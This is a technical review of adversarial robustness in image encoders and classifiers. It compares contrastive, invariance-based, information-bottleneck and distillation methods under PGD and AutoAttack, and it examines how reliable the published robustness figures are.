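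None of these networks is robust by the usual standard. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, PGD and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and the self-supervised CIFAR-10 networks to 0%. A strong attack with a small budget would test Gupta and colleagues' claim about sensitivity better than a weak attack such as FGSM, which they consider the best test, because FGSM can fail for reasons unrelated to sensitivity. Their PGD figures also vary between comparisons. At an L2 budget of 0.25, the self-supervised network's accuracy is 8.3% in one comparison and 17.1% in another, though it is lower than the supervised network's in both.

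### Evenly spread codes

Gupta and colleagues blame false negatives, which are negative pairs whose images belong to the same class. Without labels, there is no way to identify them during training. With ten equally common classes, about a tenth of the negative pairs are false.

In the numerical example, suppose the first of the two other images shows the same kind of animal and has a similarity of 0.8 instead of 0.2. The loss rises to 0.63, and its gradient pushes this image away about 13 times as hard as it pushes the dissimilar one. If every image repels every other, the codes spread evenly over the unit sphere, and the classes end up close together. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class for the supervised contrastive network, but only 1.19 times for the self-supervised one.

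How easy a classifier is to attack depends on the steepness of its encoder as well as on how closely its codes are packed. Gupta and colleagues link close packing to vulnerability by assuming that deep classifiers are typically smooth.

Their experiment with the negatives is stronger evidence. During training, they stopped treating an image as a negative if its code was too similar to that of the image being compared. They lowered the similarity threshold from 0.99 to 0.7 as the codes became more reliable. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, about half the way to the supervised contrastive network's 24.3%. False negatives therefore seem to account for some of the difference in sensitivity, at least at this small budget.

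### Conflicting results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Gupta and colleagues compared public networks trained by other groups and concluded that contrastive methods were more fragile than supervised training. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 networks with a supervised one and concluded nearly the opposite, that self-supervised networks were generally more robust.

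Four methods appear in both comparisons. SwAV groups images into equal-sized clusters, and BYOL trains one copy of a network to match another without negative pairs. The table gives accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.25/255, and PGD runs for 40 steps.

| ResNet-50 | FGSM, Gupta and colleagues | FGSM, Çağatan and colleagues | PGD, Gupta and colleagues | PGD, Çağatan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
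| Supervised | 38.2% | 38.8% | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| SimCLR | 24.3% | 24.3% | 10.9% | 26.8% |
| SwAV | 23.4% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 26.7% |
| BYOL | 39.4% | 39.4% | 32.6% | 39.8% |

The FGSM results almost match, so the networks are probably the same or very similar. The PGD results differ because Çağatan and colleagues' attack was weaker. It left SimCLR, SwAV and BYOL with higher accuracy than a single FGSM step did, and for all eight networks, 40 steps lowered accuracy slightly less than 20 did. Both results suggest that the attack searched poorly, perhaps because its step size was too large for such a small perturbation budget.

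Even so, BYOL ranks above the supervised network in both comparisons, and SimCLR and SwAV rank below it. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of methods and from averaging. Çağatan and colleagues averaged accuracy over 18 attacks on individual images. The supervised network's accuracy is 73.3% under an attack that changes a single pixel and 0.02% under an optimisation attack, so the average depends mainly on how many weak attacks it includes.

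Under a 40-step PGD attack at 0.25/255, four of the seven self-supervised networks beat the supervised one. At 1/255, none of the eight networks exceeded 1.2% accuracy. A change of 0.25/255 would be rounded away when the image is saved in an 8-bit format, so differences at that size show sensitivity but have little practical importance.

False negatives cannot fully explain the ranking. MoCoV3 is contrastive but scored 42.6%, above the supervised network's 35.4%, while DINO uses no negative pairs and scored only 25.9%. Gupta and colleagues tested a different architecture, a vision transformer, and found that DINO did better than MoCoV3, with 58.0% accuracy against 39.9% under PGD at the same budget. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances between and within classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful relation to robustness.

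The ImageNet networks also differ in how long they were trained and how their training images were altered. Çağatan and colleagues found that both factors had small effects. Under attacks on individual images, longer training changed the average accuracy of SwAV and MoCoV3 by about one point. Removing colour distortions from BYOL's training increased its average loss of accuracy from 56% to 60%.

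How the classifier was trained mattered much more. A supervised network learns its encoder and final layer together, while the self-supervised networks get a linear readout on a frozen encoder. Çağatan and colleagues transferred the ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM at 0.25/255. With linear readouts on frozen encoders, SwAV had 19.4% accuracy and the supervised network had 42.8%. After all the weights were fine-tuned, they had 79.9% and 62.3%, respectively. These results cover only FGSM, but they show that a ranking of encoders can reverse when the classifier is trained differently.

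### Clean and attacked codes, layer by layer

*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) compared self-supervised and supervised contrastive learning, using a linear layer on a frozen encoder for both. Under 20-step L∞ PGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, self-supervised contrastive networks were again less robust than supervised contrastive and ordinary supervised ones. Combining the self-supervised contrastive loss with either supervised loss improved robustness.

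They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a rescaled version of the HSIC measure, to compare every pair of layers in the networks on clean and attacked images.

Under all three methods, clean and attacked representations differed substantially after ordinary training but were very similar after adversarial training. Greater similarity, especially in layers near the end of the network, was associated with greater robustness. This association follows partly from the definition of a successful attack, since the predicted label can change only if the final representation does. Comparing layers shows where the network fails to suppress a perturbation, but not why.

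### Ignoring too much

A network can also ignore changes that matter. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered image that a person would label differently but that gives the network the same activations as the original. The definition sets no limit on the size of the change. An attack such as PGD does not search for these examples, because it searches for small changes that alter the network's prediction.

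To construct them, Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. For a 784-pixel digit, the first ten numbers are the class scores. The other 774 play no part in the prediction. The construction has three steps:

1. Run the network on two images, such as a 3 and a 7.
2. Combine the ten class scores of the 3 with the 774 unused numbers of the 7.
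3. Run the network backwards on the combined list.

The resulting image has exactly the same class scores as the 3, so the network assigns both images the same class probabilities. But on both MNIST and ImageNet, the unused activations largely determined what the image looked like. Jacobsen and colleagues could give almost any image the content of another class without changing the scores, although the unused activations change, as they must in an invertible network.

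The ImageNet network had an error rate of 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a ResNet-18, so the failure was not simply due to poor accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-152 cannot be run backwards, so Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient descent to alter one image until the network's class scores for it nearly matched those for another image. They found the same weakness.

Cross-entropy permits this because it rewards the scores for containing the label information but does not require them to use every feature that carries it. Let Z_s be the class scores and Z_n the unused numbers. Since the network is invertible,

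I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z_s) + I(Y;Z_n|Z_s)

Once the scores determine the label, the last term is zero, and minimizing cross-entropy brings no further gain. The unused numbers can still hold a second copy of the label information. A classifier trained on them alone was more accurate than the original.

Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding a marker pixel to MNIST images. The marker's position revealed the digit, so a network could classify every training image from the marker and ignore the digit's shape. As in the earlier example with two inputs, compression would not favour the shape over the marker.

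Their remedy trains a second classifier to predict the label from Z_n, while the main network learns to make it fail:

min over the network, max over the second classifier of E[ −log q(y|z_s) + log d(y|z_n) ]

Here q and d are the probabilities that the main and second classifiers give to the true label. If the second classifier can do no better than guess, the label information has to be in the scores alone. The training objective also includes a likelihood term for stability. Swapping the unused numbers between images then changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was.

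The new loss reduced the marker problem but did not solve it. When the test images had no marker, the error rate was 73.8% for a ResNet, 57.1% for the invertible network with cross-entropy and 34.7% for the invertible network with the new loss. In a second test, each digit had a characteristic background texture during training and a random one at test time. The error rates, in the same order, were 87.8%, 73.7% and 60.0%.

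### Rotation, translation and PGD

A photograph of a truck still shows a truck after a small rotation, so a classifier could ignore such changes and still label the image correctly. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) asked whether training a classifier to ignore them affects its resistance to PGD.

Exact invariance alone gives no protection against adversarial attacks. If a classifier always returns the same label for an image and its rotated copy, rotating a successful adversarial example for the original image produces one for the rotated image, with a perturbation of the same L∞ size.

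Kamath and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random rotations of up to 180 degrees. As the range of rotations grew, predictions became more stable under rotation but less stable under PGD, even at budgets as small as 2/255. The same happened with shifts, and with networks that have rotational symmetry built into their architecture. The average distance to the decision boundary also shrank. Conversely, adversarial training with larger budgets made predictions less stable under rotation.

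The table gives results for one architecture, VGG16. The attack is PGD at 8/255, and the rotation angles are random, up to 180 degrees.

| Training | Clean | PGD at 8/255 | Rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.05% | 34.0% |
| Random rotations | 85.0% | 0% | 83.8% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| Adversarial, then random rotations | 85.5% | 0% | 84.0% |
| Adversarial on rotated images | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
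| Rotations first, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6% | 37.2% | 63.0% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered accuracy under PGD by 12 points and clean accuracy by over 25 points, so robust accuracy rose from 56% to 60% of clean accuracy. The drop in robust accuracy may therefore come from giving a network of fixed size a harder task, rather than from a conflict between the two kinds of robustness. The last row supports this reading. When Kamath and colleagues gradually increased the range of rotations and the attack budget during training, the network did better on all three measures than one trained with both at full strength from the start.

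They also proved a trade-off in a version of the toy problem by Tsipras and others, where the first input agrees with the label with probability p and the rest are weakly informative. Rotation rearranges only the weak inputs. If accuracy under attack is at least 1 − η, accuracy under random rotation is at most ηp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% accuracy under attack can classify at most 19% of rotated examples correctly.

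A classifier that uses only the first input is 95% accurate in both tests, because rotation doesn't move that input and a small perturbation cannot flip it. The theorem restricts only classifiers built to exceed that accuracy. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proved a stronger conflict when an attacker chooses the rotations and shifts. In its model, the attacker can move the informative input and hide it among the others, so a classifier that relies on this input to resist L∞ attacks is vulnerable to the spatial attack.

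### Current image encoders

Designers now often reuse one large pretrained encoder for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn without labels by matching the codes of different views of an image. CLIP and SigLIP learn by matching images with text.

These encoders handle many ordinary changes well. With a linear readout, DINOv3 had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-C among the encoders compared in *DINOv3* (2025). The comparison also includes ImageNet-Adversarial, but this is a set of photographs chosen for their difficulty, so a high score on it is not evidence of resistance to gradient attacks.

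Ordinary pretrained encoders still fail under gradient attacks at budgets well below 8/255. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a small DINOv2 encoder with 50-step PGD at an L∞ budget of 3/255, with steps large enough to cross the allowed region twice. They also attacked PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images, by moving its SigLIP encoder's code as far as possible from the clean image's code. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP inside LLaVA, another such model.

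| Encoder and task | Attack | Clean score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, classification | PGD, 3/255 | 94.9% | 0% |
| DINOv2, segmentation (overlap with true regions) | PGD, 3/255 | 79.3% | 10.5% |
| DINOv2, image retrieval (average precision) | PGD, 3/255 | 84.5% | 0.5% |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma, yes/no questions | PGD on the code, 3/255 | 95.9% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP in PaliGemma, yes/no questions | SIA on the code, 3/255 | 95.9% | 71.0% |
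| CLIP in LLaVA, question answering | L∞ attack, 4/255 | 54.6% | 14.0% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP in LLaVA, question answering | L∞ attack, 4/255 | 48.5% | 30.9% |

SIA averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image. It lowered PaliGemma's score more than PGD did at the same budget, so the PGD score overstates that model's robustness. Neither attack aimed at a particular wrong answer, so a more direct attack might lower the score further.

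Larger encoders are not necessarily more robust. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defence on three sizes of DINOv2 under 20-step PGD at 8/255, and the smallest encoder, with 22 million parameters, worked best. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) describes DINOv2 as extremely vulnerable, even to attacks that target its representations without using the downstream task.

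Some models appear more robust. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), untargeted PGD lowered Llama 3.2 Vision's accuracy by only about ten points, and larger perturbation budgets lowered it little further. Accuracy can also level off because the attack has stopped working, so this result needs the usual checks for gradient masking.

Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images produced the clearest improvement in the table. It more than doubled CLIP's question-answering score at 4/255 and lowered the clean score by six points. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applies the same kind of fine-tuning, called FARE, to DINO and DINOv2.

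## Adding representation objectives to adversarial training

A stronger attack can cut the measured robust accuracy of a network trained only on clean images from 40% to zero. Estimates for adversarially trained networks change much less. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the HSIC penalty, tested 18 combinations of network and adversarial training method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In every case, accuracy was three to six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. If a representation objective adds a few points of real robustness, that gain should be detectable in these networks.

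Most of these methods share one design:

L = L_adv + λ · R(Z)

L_adv is the loss from adversarial training, R(Z) is a term that depends on the representation, and λ sets the strength of R(Z). The fair baseline is the same training with λ = 0.

### The HSIC penalty with attacked training images

Wang and colleagues added their penalty to three kinds of adversarial training: ordinary PGD training, TRADES and MART. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities for a clean image and its attacked copy. MART gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong. The HSIC terms use the clean images, and the attacked images enter only the adversarial loss. On CIFAR-10, the penalty for dependence on the image was 12 to 60 times weaker than in their experiments without adversarial training.

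The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, first without the penalty and then with it. The L∞ budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets.

| Image set and network | Base training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | PGD | 98.40 → 98.66 | 89.63 → 94.35 | 86.62 → 91.57 |
| MNIST, LeNet | TRADES | 97.64 → 97.64 | 93.27 → 93.49 | 89.66 → 89.99 |
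| MNIST, LeNet | MART | 98.29 → 98.23 | 93.55 → 94.64 | 88.36 → 89.99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | 84.71 → 85.73 | 47.54 → 48.32 | 43.42 → 44.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.07 → 84.10 | 52.36 → 52.92 | 49.38 → 49.43 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | MART | 82.15 → 82.44 | 53.67 → 53.89 | 47.97 → 48.21 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | PGD | 86.63 → 87.91 | 50.59 → 51.17 | 47.25 → 47.60 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | TRADES | 85.66 → 85.61 | 55.67 → 56.51 | 52.71 → 53.53 |
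| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | MART | 85.94 → 85.52 | 49.46 → 51.81 | 45.48 → 46.99 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | PGD | 59.91 → 63.84 | 25.38 → 27.21 | 20.91 → 21.61 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | TRADES | 60.29 → 60.55 | 30.96 → 31.57 | 26.91 → 27.46 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | MART | 58.42 → 58.93 | 28.19 → 30.16 | 25.09 → 25.21 |

Accuracy under AutoAttack rose in all twelve comparisons, but outside MNIST the average gain was only 0.6 points. Gains were sometimes larger under PGD. With MART on CIFAR-100, for example, the gain was 1.97 points under PGD and 0.12 under AutoAttack.

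The standard deviations across runs under AutoAttack ranged from 0.06 to 0.18 points, so most of the gains are too large for the random seed to explain. The exceptions are the gains of 0.05 points with TRADES on ResNet-18 and 0.12 points with MART on CIFAR-100.

Tuning the penalty's two weights matters about as much as adding the penalty. Wang and colleagues chose the weights using a validation set. For the WideResNet trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, they report four settings that use both HSIC terms. Two gave 53.53% and 53.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other two gave 52.78% and 52.66%, practically the same as the 52.71% without either term.

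Their ablations on this network also show that each term on its own was worse than plain TRADES, and only the combination was better. With only the compression term, which reduces dependence on the image, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 45.33% and clean accuracy to 80.19%. With only the term that preserves dependence on the label, accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.50%.

On MNIST, by contrast, where L∞ robustness is easier to achieve than on the other image sets, compression through the image term accounted for most of the gain. The image term alone raised accuracy from 86.62% to 90.95%, the label term alone to 88.21%, and both together to 91.57%. (According to the caption, these networks used TRADES, but the results for the main setting match those for PGD training.)

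### The same penalty without attacked images

Without adversarial training, the penalty raised MNIST accuracy under 40-step PGD from 0% to 8.33% at best, which is still below chance.

The CIFAR-10 result looks better. A ResNet-18 with the penalty had 95.35% clean accuracy and 34.85% under 20-step PGD, compared with 95.32% and 8.57% for an ordinary network. But the gain depended on a very narrow range of settings. With the label weight fixed at 0.05, only the image weight varied:

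| Weight on the image term | HSIC(X,Z), last hidden layer | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 30.12 | 5.23% |
| 0.005 | 11.56 | 23.73% |
| 0.006 | 6.07 | 34.85% |
| 0.007 | 4.81 | 15.80% |
| 0.008 | 4.44 | 8.43% |

Dependence on the image fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose and then collapsed. The ordinary network's 8.57% accuracy under attack is also suspicious, since Korshunova and colleagues' stronger attacks reduced every ordinary CIFAR-10 network to zero at the same budget. Wang and colleagues did run AutoAttack on the penalised network, but they show the results only as a curve over several budgets. They describe the gain without adversarial training as modest.

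*IB-RAR* (Xu, Perin and Picek, 2023), a follow-up, gives clearer reason for caution. It applied the HSIC penalty only to the layers where it seemed to help most, and switched off the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that were least related to the label. Without adversarial training, a VGG16 network had 35.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD, but a ResNet-18 with the same method had only 5.37%.

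Xu and colleagues then had PGD maximise the whole training loss, including the HSIC terms, instead of cross-entropy alone. This lowered the VGG16 network's accuracy to 15.38%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 raised accuracy to 22.64%, which shouldn't happen if the attack is searching well. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 15.38% and could be much lower.

The gain from Xu and colleagues' method held up better with adversarial training. Accuracy under 100-step PGD rose from 42.01% to 44.60%, and the attack on the whole loss was weaker than ordinary PGD. They did not run the full AutoAttack ensemble, so this 2.6-point gain is less certain than Wang and colleagues' smaller ones. When Xu and colleagues computed the penalty on attacked images, accuracy rose or stayed about the same under PGD but fell under other attacks, which suggests that the penalty had adapted to the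 training attack.

### Copying a robust teacher

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns from a teacher network's output probabilities, called soft labels, instead of from the correct labels alone. For example, a photograph with the ordinary label "cat" might have a soft label that gives a 70% probability to "cat" and 25% to "dog".

*Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) found that a student can inherit robustness from an adversarially trained teacher, whereas ordinary teachers are known to produce non-robust students. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) attributes the improvement to the robust teacher's soft labels, which describe its behaviour more fully than ordinary labels can.

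Kuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Information Bottleneck Distillation*, added a term on the representation. The student learns from the robust teacher's soft labels and also copies its internal features on attacked images:

L = (1 − α) · CE(clean) + α · CE(attacked) + β · Σ aᵢⱼ ‖tᵢ − sⱼ‖²

CE is the cross-entropy with the soft labels. The vectors tᵢ and sⱼ are the features of teacher layer i and student layer j, after a transformation that makes them comparable. The attention module learns the weights aᵢⱼ, which determine which student layer should copy which teacher layer.

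The squared distance stands in for the bottleneck's compression term. Like the CEB penalty, it pulls features towards a target, but the target is the teacher's code for each image rather than a class mean. A student that copies its teacher perfectly keeps as much information about the image as the teacher does, so the term compresses the student's features only if the teacher's are already compressed.

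*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second teacher, trained only on clean images, to recover some clean accuracy. In the "double" version, the clean teacher supplies soft labels for clean images, and in the "joint" version the student also copies its features. The student is a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, and the robust teacher is a WideResNet with 46 million.

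| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 student | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, no attention module |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robust teacher | 83.25% | 51.81% | 51.93% |
| Two teachers, double | 84.08% | 51.69% | 51.22% |
| Two teachers, joint | 84.02% | 51.89% | 51.36% |

Removing the attention module from the original method left clean accuracy at 83.25% and raised robust accuracy by 0.12 points, so the method's success does not depend on the learned weights. This makes sense because all the weights became equal within about a dozen epochs in this set-up. The two-teacher versions lost about half a point without the module, and Takahashi and colleagues conclude that it helps those versions early in training.

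The ablation doesn't show whether copying features helps, because a student can still copy features when every pair of layers has equal weight. A comparison with soft labels alone is more informative. In the same study's overview of methods, accuracy under AutoAttack is 49.75% for TRADES, 51.49% for robust soft labels, and 51.78% for soft labels with feature copying. About 1.7 points of the gain over TRADES came with the soft labels and 0.3 with the features, though this split is approximate because the methods also differ in other details. On CIFAR-100, feature copying came with a larger gain, from 28.39% to 29.04%.

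Differences this small need repeated runs to confirm them, and the study reports none. The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. If an attack fools exactly one of two networks on 10% of the 10,000 test images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.3 points. The 0.12-point change from removing attention and the 0.08-point advantage of the joint version could therefore both be due to chance.

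The 0.77-point gain in clean accuracy is more credible, but the study's claim of a better overall balance is fragile. It measures balance by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, 2cr/(c + r), which is 64.16 for the joint version. The one-teacher method reached 64.19, with 83.65% clean accuracy and 52.07% under AutoAttack, when α was lowered from 0.9 to 0.85 and the regularisation set-up was different. The joint version also takes about 1.5 times as long to train.

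### Contrastive learning with attacked views

Contrastive learning with random crops and colour shifts leaves out almost all of the changes available to an attacker. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, added them without using labels. For each image, the method works as follows:

1. Make two randomly altered copies of the image.
2. Use PGD to perturb the first copy, within a budget of 8/255, so that the contrastive loss is as high as possible. This pushes its code away from its partner's and towards the codes of other images.
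3. Train the encoder to give both copies and the attacked copy similar codes.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, clean and then under PGD at 8/255.

| Training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive (SimCLR) | 91.25%, 0.63% | 92.69%, 0.07% |
| Attacked views, ordinary linear readout | 83.71%, 40.27% | 85.99%, 43.56% |
| Attacked views, adversarially trained readout | 80.43%, 47.69% | 80.79%, 45.33% |
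| Attacked views, then adversarial fine-tuning | 80.26%, 40.77% | 82.72%, 50.60% |
| The same, keeping the contrastive loss | 91.34%, 49.66% | 84.67%, 52.44% |
| Adversarial training with labels | 81.63%, 44.50% | 84.03%, 46.76% |
| TRADES | 77.03%, 48.01% | 82.10%, 53.49% |

Replacing one of the random changes with the worst one PGD could find raised accuracy from almost zero to over 40%. Increasing the attack from 20 to 100 steps lowered ResNet-18's accuracy only from 40.27% to 39.74%.

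Robustness depended heavily on the quality of the training attack. When Kim and colleagues had the attack minimise the cosine similarity of the codes instead of maximising the contrastive loss, accuracy under PGD was only 9.30%. An invariance objective seems to protect only against the worst-case changes that training can find.

The evidence that attacked views improve on adversarial training with labels is mixed. Pretraining on them before adversarial fine-tuning helped the ResNet-50 but hurt the ResNet-18. Keeping the contrastive loss during fine-tuning beat plain adversarial training on both networks but did worse than TRADES on the ResNet-50. The ResNet-18's 91.34% clean accuracy would be remarkably high for a network this robust, and the ResNet-50 didn't repeat it. The main results do not include AutoAttack, the obvious check on robustness.

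Kim and colleagues also report better robustness to L1 and L2 attacks, which none of the networks were trained on. Their L2 attack may have been weak, though. At a budget of 0.5, it still left an undefended ResNet-18 with 12.96% accuracy. When the budget doubled from 0.25 to 0.5, accuracy fell by 13 points for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 but by less than 3 for the one trained on attacked views.

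### The attacked image as a second view

Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information*, combine compression with invariance. They treat a clean image x and its attacked copy x′ as two views of the same thing. By the chain rule, the information in the code z about x splits into three parts:

I(x;z) = I(x;z|x′) + I(x;x′) − I(x;x′|z)

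The first part is information the code keeps about the clean image that the attacked image doesn't share. The second is all the information the two images share, and the third is the shared information that the code has lost. Ordinary compression reduces the total, whereas this method is meant to reduce the first and third parts.

Yu and colleagues prove that the first part is at most the KL divergence between the code distributions of the two images. Their loss adds a symmetric version of this divergence to the cross-entropy on clean and attacked images. It also rewards a high HSIC between the two codes, which discourages the network from giving every image the same code.

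Unlike the VIB and CEB penalties, the divergence measures how far an attack moves the code. VIB and CEB do not distinguish between the two Gaussian encoders in the earlier example. Under an attack with a budget of 0.1, the encoders' divergences are 0.0008 and 8 nats, so this penalty strongly favours the robust encoder.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, the results were:

| Training | Clean | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
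|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.59% | 47.58% | 42.11% |
| TRADES | 81.83% | 52.04% | 49.54% |
| MART | 81.57% | 53.07% | 50.60% |
| Multi-view bottleneck | 81.87% | 54.30% | 57.40% |

The multi-view network's 57.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost seven points above MART's, is an overestimate. AutoAttack should be stronger than 40-step PGD, and it was for the other three methods, but the multi-view network scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. The network has a random layer before its last layer, while the standard version of AutoAttack is designed for deterministic networks, and the paper does not mention averaging gradients over the noise. The more plausible gain over MART is the 1.2 points under PGD, which might also shrink if PGD averaged its gradients. The same reversal appeared with a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, at 55.11% under PGD and 57.70% under AutoAttack.

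It is also unclear how much it matters that the penalty acts on the representation. Yu and colleagues also applied their penalty to the output probabilities instead, much as TRADES does. On the ResNet-18, the best accuracy under 20-step PGD was 55.56% with this version and 55.58% with the penalty on the representation. On the WideResNet, penalizing the representation was better by 0.74 points. Most of the benefit thus seems to come from making the network respond similarly to clean and attacked images, whether in its representation or its output probabilities.

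### Gains compared with model size and data

Changes in clean and robust accuracy, in percentage points, put these methods on a common scale. All rows are for CIFAR-10 unless marked.

| Change | Clean | Robust | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC penalty added to TRADES, WideResNet | −0.05 | +0.82 | AutoAttack |
| HSIC penalty added to PGD training, CIFAR-100 | +3.93 | +0.70 | AutoAttack |
| Feature copying in addition to soft labels | +0.22 | +0.29 | AutoAttack |
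| Joint version with a second teacher | +0.77 | +0.08 | AutoAttack |
| Multi-view bottleneck instead of MART, ResNet-18 | +0.30 | +1.23 | 40-step PGD |
| One-teacher student with 21 instead of 11 million parameters | +0.31 | +1.74 | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet instead of ResNet-18, both with TRADES | +1.59 | +3.33 | AutoAttack |

Only some of these results support a claim of higher robustness. The HSIC penalty on the WideResNet raised robust accuracy at almost the same clean accuracy. The second teacher improved clean accuracy without changing robustness, and the HSIC penalty on CIFAR-100 did mostly the same. Better clean accuracy can be valuable, but it doesn't make the classifier harder to attack. A harmonic mean hides this distinction. About four fifths of the joint version's improvement on that score came from clean images.

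A single pair of clean and robust accuracies cannot show that a method has a better trade-off, because most methods have a setting that raises one accuracy while lowering the other. Yu and colleagues made a better comparison by varying the penalty strengths in their method, TRADES and MART. Their method had higher robust accuracy at similar clean accuracy, though only under 20-step PGD.

Larger networks and more training data bring much bigger gains. In April 2026, the leading network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at 8/255. This very large WideResNet was trained on 50 million additional synthetic images. The best CIFAR-100 network with the HSIC penalty had 27.46% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best network published by 2023 already had 71.07% robust accuracy, again with 50 million synthetic images, compared with 53.53% for the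 best HSIC network. These gaps combine the effects of size, data and training method. None of the experiments above tested whether a representation objective still helps at that scale.

MeanSparse, the second entry on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, comes closest to such a test. It makes the leading network's internal features sparser after training. This appeared to raise robust accuracy under AutoAttack by two points, to 44.78%. However, an attack that replaced the sparsifying step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

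## What a robustness curve says about a representation

A robustness curve plots a classifier's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed such curves as a fuller alternative to scores at a single budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) found that 12 of 22 recent conference papers on robustness reported results for only one budget.

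Papers on representation objectives often treat a higher curve as a sign of a better representation. This inference holds only if the classifier is as robust as the curve suggests and its robustness comes from a better representation.

### Reading a curve

The curve starts at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero. Its height at any larger budget is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the attack found no adversarial example within that budget. If the curve falls from 60% at 2/255 to 20% at 4/255, the smallest successful change the attack found was between those two sizes for 40% of the images. The attack may have missed smaller ones, so the true curve may be lower but cannot be higher.

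The curve depends on the decoder and the attack as well as the encoder. Multiplying a decoder's scores by 100 can make PGD fail even though the encoder and the predicted labels stay the same. Ghofrani and colleagues built classifiers from adversarially trained contrastive encoders in two ways, either fitting an ordinary linear layer to the encoder or adversarially fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning gave clearly higher accuracy under PGD. The choice made little difference for supervised contrastive encoders, so the gap between the two kinds of encoder depends on which method is used. Ghofrani and colleagues also attacked the encoders alone, which removes the decoder from the comparison.

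A recent MNIST experiment shows how much the choice of attack can matter. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 45 small networks on single-step attacks and three more on clean images. One of the attacks was FGSM. Another, which they call the L∞ attack, changes the pixel with the largest gradient by the full budget and the other pixels by less. Both attacks have the same L∞ budget, but an ordinary network lost 23.2 points of accuracy under FGSM and 5.5 under the L∞ attack.

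When each network faced the attack it was trained on, the networks trained on the weaker L∞ attack lost the least accuracy, but attacks moved their representations further than those of the other adversarially trained networks. Ismalej and colleagues concluded that accuracy and representation geometry can rank defences in opposite orders. However, the two measures agree when these networks all face the same attack, FGSM at the largest budget. In the table, displacement is the average distance that the attack moves a representation, relative to the typical distance between the representations of two clean inputs.

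| Training | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| L∞ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Even under a single attack, two curves can cross. Risse and colleagues used PGD on five small CIFAR-10 networks and reported error rates, which convert to these accuracies:

| Training | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
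| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Minimising a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

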